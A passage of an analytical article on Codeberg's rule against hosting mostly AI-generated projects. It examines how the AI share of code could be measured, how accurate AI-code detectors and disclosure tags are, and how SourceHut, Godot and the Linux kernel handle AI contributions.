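Borisov noted in July that Codeberg had not explained how it would decide whether a project is mostly AI-generated. Counting lines, which looks like the simplest method, would favor projects that already have a lot of human-written code. Agents wrote 15,000 of the map editor's 80,000 lines, or 19%. If agents keep writing three-quarters of its new lines, its maintainers can add another 100,000 lines before the generated share reaches half. A new project developed the same way would break the rule from the start.

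The result also depends on which lines count. If a developer writes a 3,000-line program by hand and has an agent add 4,000 lines of tests, the repository is 57% generated even though the program itself is handwritten. Somebody would also have to decide whether to count documentation, configuration files and copied libraries.

Counting commits is no better. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), a study of coding agents on GitHub, found repositories in which agents had co-authored most of the commits, but a commit can correct one spelling mistake or add an entire module. An agent that commits every few minutes would also seem to have done more than a person who commits once a day.

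Editing makes the question even harder. If an agent drafts a function and a developer rewrites half of it, either could reasonably count as the author. The project picoclaw asks contributors to classify their changes, and *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) quotes its definitions. Code is "mostly AI-generated" if AI drafted it and the contributor modified it significantly, and "fully AI-generated" if the contributor only reviewed and validated it. By these definitions, most of the recipe manager's code is fully AI-generated, despite the careful review.

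Codeberg's reasons for the ban call for different measures. For copyright, Codeberg would count the code that a person wrote or creatively reworked. For security, it would count the code that no competent person has checked. For running costs, it would measure gigabytes and computing time and ignore authorship.

Moderators could refuse a large share of new software if they treated every trace of a coding agent as proof that a project was mostly AI-generated. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found such traces in 72% to 76% of 12,794 new projects, compared with 26% to 33% of about 128,000 older ones. A trace may come from a single small change, though, and Codeberg probably attracts fewer people who use agents.

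### How well detectors work

Software that detects AI-written code could in principle estimate the share without relying on the developer's honesty. One of the newest detectors comes from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*. They made two versions of a small code model, training one further on human-written files and the other on files by recent LLMs, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. For each token *x* in a file, they calculated

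*s* = log *p*(AI) − log *p*(human)

Here *p*(AI) and *p*(human) are the probabilities that the two versions assign to *x*, given the code before it. A positive *s* means the token is more typical of AI-written code. The average of *s* over all the tokens is the file's score. The researchers improved on this with a second model that works on blocks of 8 or 16 lines.

With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of the human-written files in the test, the best version of the detector caught 48% of the files that an LLM had written or changed. Files that mixed human and AI code were much harder to detect. Given one mixed file and one human-written file, the detector scored the mixed file higher about three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time for random guessing.

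The researchers then ran the detector on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, which LLMs are very unlikely to have written. It wrongly flagged only 0.55% to 0.81% of them. When it judged single lines instead of whole files, it wrongly flagged 17% of lines. At that rate, it would flag about 1,700 lines of a 10,000-line handwritten program as AI-written.

Codeberg's clause depends on whether AI wrote *most* of a project, so the platform would need something close to the line-by-line result. The file score only estimates whether AI wrote *any* part of a file. *HybridCodeAuthorship* (Patterson, Wang and Faulkner, 2026) presents a test set of Python files in which human and AI-written lines alternate. The new detector ranked an AI-written line in this set above a human one only 59% of the time. At the file level, it caught 19% of files with AI-written code while wrongly flagging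 1% of the rest.

A developer may be able to avoid detection more often just by removing comments. When Xu, Liu and colleagues left comments out of the score, a simpler version of their detector caught 21% of the AI-involved files instead of 47%.

Older detectors also perform badly on unfamiliar kinds of software. For *AICD Bench* (2026), Orel, Azizov and colleagues trained detectors mainly on solutions to programming puzzles, then tested them on research code and general software. The average score fell from 0.63 to 0.20, on a scale where 1 is perfect, even when the programming language had appeared in training. In a separate test, the best detector had to distinguish human, AI-written and hybrid code, as well as AI code designed to look human. It recognised 77% of the human samples but labelled 58% of the hybrid samples as fully AI-written, a mistake that could lead Codeberg to remove a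 mixed but permitted project.

As a rough estimate, suppose that 30,000 of Codeberg's 300,000 repositories are mostly generated, and that a scanner is as accurate on whole projects as the new detector was on files in its makers' own test. With a 48% detection rate and a 0.8% false-positive rate, scanning every repository would correctly flag 14,400 projects, miss 15,600 and wrongly flag about 2,200. Around 13% of the flags would be false, or 27% if the detection rate were 19%, as on the mixed Python files. Volunteers would have to examine thousands of cases by hand, so Codeberg has good reason not to spend much on automatic scanning.

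### Disclosure and other traces

Moderators can look for simpler clues. Some agents add their name to each commit or leave a configuration file in the repository. Participants in *Codeberg new LLM policy* also mentioned exaggerated descriptions full of emoji. These clues work only if the developer leaves them in place.

Few developers disclose AI use even when a project asks them to. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) examined eight well-known scientific Python projects that all ask for disclosure. In the median project, 4.56% of pull requests in 2026 included a disclosure. Across eleven quantum-computing projects, only three of which ask for disclosure, the median was 0.43%. Nobody knows how many of the other pull requests were made with AI.

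Some projects require contributors to remove traces of AI use. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) reports that the Python library `requests` accepts AI-assisted code but makes contributors delete any tag that names an LLM as co-author, because they must take responsibility for every line themselves. A Git history without such tags is therefore weak evidence that people wrote the code.

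### Enforcing the clause case by case

Codeberg promised in July not to carry out a mass deletion and said its moderators wouldn't begin by listing every affected repository. They would work out how to apply the rule from cases like those in the guidelines. As of early December, Codeberg does not appear to have announced any removals under the clause or published a definition of "mostly". Moderators may have contacted some developers privately, so the clause could have had effects that outsiders can't see.

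Case-by-case enforcement works well enough for the chat server. Administrators would notice the load, find an agent's name on hundreds of commits a day and ask the developer to move. They wouldn't need a detector or an exact percentage. They could already refuse the project for excessive resource use, but the clause gives them another ground that is harder to dispute. One participant in the *Codeberg new LLM policy* thread thought this was the clause's whole purpose.

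Others in the thread expected the rule to discourage mostly AI-generated projects even without enforcement. A member of the association doubted that Codeberg could catch nearly all of them but valued the message to prospective users. Another participant expected little change because people who choose Codeberg tend to avoid AI anyway. These were guesses, but a rule can influence people who want to follow it even if moderators never check.

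The recipe manager's developer is worse off. The project might stay on Codeberg for years until somebody reports it after an unrelated argument. Moderators could then remove it under the clause or leave it alone under the guidelines, and either decision would be defensible. Ronacher predicted that the vague wording would leave the details to moderators and to a community that is already stricter than the text. Codeberg's rule on private repositories is also lenient, but it includes a figure of 100 MB, so users have some idea of what is allowed.

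The clause also gives developers a reason to hide their use of AI. Suppose two people publish nearly identical generated programs. One labels the generated files and keeps the agent's name in the Git history, while the other removes every sign of AI use. Moderators have evidence against only the honest developer. Hiding AI use undermines the copyright reason for the clause, because accurate records make the licence on a partly generated program easier to understand and enforce.

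### SourceHut's ban on nearly all LLM use

A total ban avoids the problem of defining "mostly". Under SourceHut's terms, announced in August and applied to new projects from 10 September, a single generated function breaks the rule. Moderators still have to know that an LLM wrote it, and SourceHut doesn't plan to use detection software or search for hidden AI use. It relies on users' honesty, as it does when it offers cheaper accounts to people who say they can't afford the full price. If it finds that somebody lied about using AI, it will suspend their account.

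SourceHut mentions practical reasons, including vibe-coded projects that waste build time and are often abandoned. But it admits that its rationale "is more about politics and ethics than anything else". Its biggest concern is the climate, and it also objects to the exploitation of workers, the concentration of wealth and the use of AI for surveillance. It argues that forges have a particular duty to act on AI because they know software well.

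SourceHut's rule fits those reasons. Existing projects may keep their AI-written code if they stop adding more, and people may host copies of outside projects, such as Linux, that accept AI-assisted changes. These exceptions make sense if the aim is to stop SourceHut's users from supporting AI companies through their own work. Concerns about copyright, security and disk space don't explain them as well, because old generated code has the same copyright and security problems as new code, and a copy of Linux takes up disk space whoever wrote it. Codeberg's clause does little to stop its users from supporting AI companies, because it lets a developer use an agent every day as long as the agent's code stays in the minority.

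### Godot's limits on contributors

Godot, a free game engine, receives more pull requests than its few qualified reviewers can handle, and AI has made pull requests easier to produce. Reviewers used to accept the tedious work partly because their comments taught newcomers, some of whom later became maintainers. A contributor who just passes the comments to an LLM doesn't learn from them.

The rules Godot announced in 2026 prohibit vibe coding, autonomous agents and substantial pieces of AI-generated code. Contributors may use AI for small jobs such as code completion but must disclose any use of it in writing code. They may not use it to write messages to maintainers, although they may machine-translate their own words.

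These rules serve Codeberg's concerns about collaboration and reviewers' time. They apply when someone asks for another person's attention, which uploading a project to a forge doesn't normally do. One rule requires people with three or fewer accepted pull requests to get permission before proposing a new feature or a major restructuring. Maintainers can enforce it without detecting AI, since they can check that number in seconds. It also restricts overambitious beginners who write everything by hand.

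### Human responsibility in the Linux kernel

Hora and colleagues classified 281 AI policies from popular projects and found that 83.3% allow or encourage AI-written code, while 14.9% forbid it. About two-thirds require substantial human involvement, such as reviewing and testing the code, and nearly half require disclosure. These are rules for contributors, so they don't show what a code host should do.

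For example, the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* requires contributors to review AI-generated code and check its licensing. This serves the security and copyright reasons more directly than a limit on the share of generated code, because contributors have to do the checks that Codeberg fears nobody has done.

The kernel's disclosure rule has been less successful. Contributors had to add an "Assisted-by" tag that named the AI tool. In July, the patch *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (Brauner, 2026) shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM" because naming the models gave AI companies free advertising. In the discussion of that change, the kernel developer Vlastimil Babka wrote that nobody could enforce the tag, because some people deny using an LLM even when a submission shows many signs of it, and there is "no definite proof".

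By October, about 10% of the 18,533 changes in the forthcoming Linux 7.3 had the tag, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Developers believed that actual AI use was much higher. Some contributors didn't know about the requirement and others deliberately ignored it, so the developer Sasha Levin proposed dropping it. Several leading maintainers supported the proposal, but it was not yet part of the kernel in mid-October. Laurent Pinchart, another developer, replied that clear expectations are still useful when some people disregard them, which is also the best defence of Codeberg's loosely enforced clause.

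Maintainers still want to know when a contributor has used an LLM. In the thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, two of them said it helps them decide how to review a change. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes an LWN report that contributors would put the disclosure in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of changes, instead of the permanent changelog. LPAR objects that this would make it harder to tell later which parts of Linux have copyright. So disclosure to reviewers can help with security without leaving the record that copyright owners may need.

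Codeberg could ask for something similar from the projects it hosts. A project's author would name a person who has read the code and label the generated files. Moderators with doubts could ask the author how a particular part works. An LLM could help with the answer, so the test would be imperfect, but it would at least check for human oversight instead of authorship. Hora and colleagues describe an even simpler check at the testing tool Vitest, where maintainers label suspicious pull requests "maybe automated" and close them after three days unless a real person responds.

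### Limits on storage and computing

*To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examines how 67 free-software projects and communities handle AI contributions. Some prohibit them, some set conditions for using AI, and others apply their existing standards to everyone without special rules for AI. For a forge, the equivalent of this last approach would be resource limits that apply to every project, whether or not it uses AI.

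Codeberg already has storage thresholds and reviews heavy users. It could add a monthly allowance of computing time, with more for projects that can show they have users or several active developers. The chat server might use up its allowance in a few days, while the recipe manager and the subtitle script would stay well below theirs. The map editor's developers could ask for more. The same limit would apply to a wasteful build process whether a person or an agent wrote it.

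Such limits address the concern about costs better than the clause does, but they do nothing about licences, security or the ethics of AI. Developers could try to get around them by spreading a project over several accounts. Administrators could investigate this using their servers' records of each account's computing time, whereas Git can't reliably show who wrote a line of code.
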